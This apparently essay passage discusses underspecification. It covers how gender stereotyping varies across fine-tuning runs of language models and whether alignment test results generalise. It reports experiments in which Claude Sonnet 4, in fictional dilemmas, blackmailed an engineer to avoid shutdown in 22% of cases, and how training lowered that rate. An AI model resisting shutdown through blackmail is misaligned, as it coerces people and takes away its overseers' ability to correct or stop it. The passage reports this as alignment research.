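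In one task, the model rates how similar two sentences are. The researchers compared its rating for the pair "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for the pair "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A model that ignores gender should rate both pairs about equally. They repeated this for many professions and correlated the difference between the two ratings with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. In the other task, the model decides whether a pronoun refers to a person named by profession or to someone else in the sentence.

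| | Sentence similarity | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the ordinary test | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy |
| Correlation with women's share of each profession | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Spearman's correlation between the two measures | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The confidence intervals for both Spearman correlations include zero or come close to it. A model therefore doesn't need to rely heavily on gender to do well on the ordinary test, and choosing the highest-scoring run would do little to avoid stereotyping. The range on the pronoun task was about as wide as the range earlier research had found across entirely different types of model (0.31 to 0.55).

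The differences were also systematic, in that models that shared a pretraining seed tended to show similar levels of stereotyping, especially on the pronoun task, even after separate fine-tuning runs. An engineer who downloads one pretrained model and fine-tunes it many times would see only part of the possible variation in stereotyping.

### From accuracy to honesty

Developers of AI assistants also care about a model's dispositions, such as whether it is honest or accepts being shut down. They can test these in only some situations, so they need to know whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour elsewhere.

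*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The main tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three such tests.

The team first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the assistant's values and ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But the team reports that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

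A different dataset also brought the rate to about 1%, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In its examples, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The model trained on it did best overall on misaligned behaviour in an older version of Anthropic's audit, so two models with almost the same test score behaved differently there.

This comparison parallels underspecification but doesn't test accuracy-on-the-line, because the team compared only a few models, trained them on deliberately different data, and measured rates of misbehaviour rather than accuracy. The dilemmas were also close to one model's training data and far from the other's, so the two models' scores mean different things, just as ImageNet accuracy means something different for CLIP than for a network trained on ImageNet.

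Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a written description of how a model should behave, before alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could still adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec their documents had discussed. The fine-tuning examples evidently fit more than one set of values. But the researchers varied the documents on purpose, so the result doesn't show how much values would differ between runs of one unchanged pipeline.

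To look for a line in honesty, researchers would need to score many models on one honesty test that resembles their training and another that doesn't, then plot the results. They would also need several seeds per recipe to measure the residual spread. The first test would have to be hard enough to separate the models. If most of them misbehaved about 1% of the time, as the two versions of Claude did, their points would bunch at one edge of the plot, and even large differences on the second test would form a nearly vertical line.
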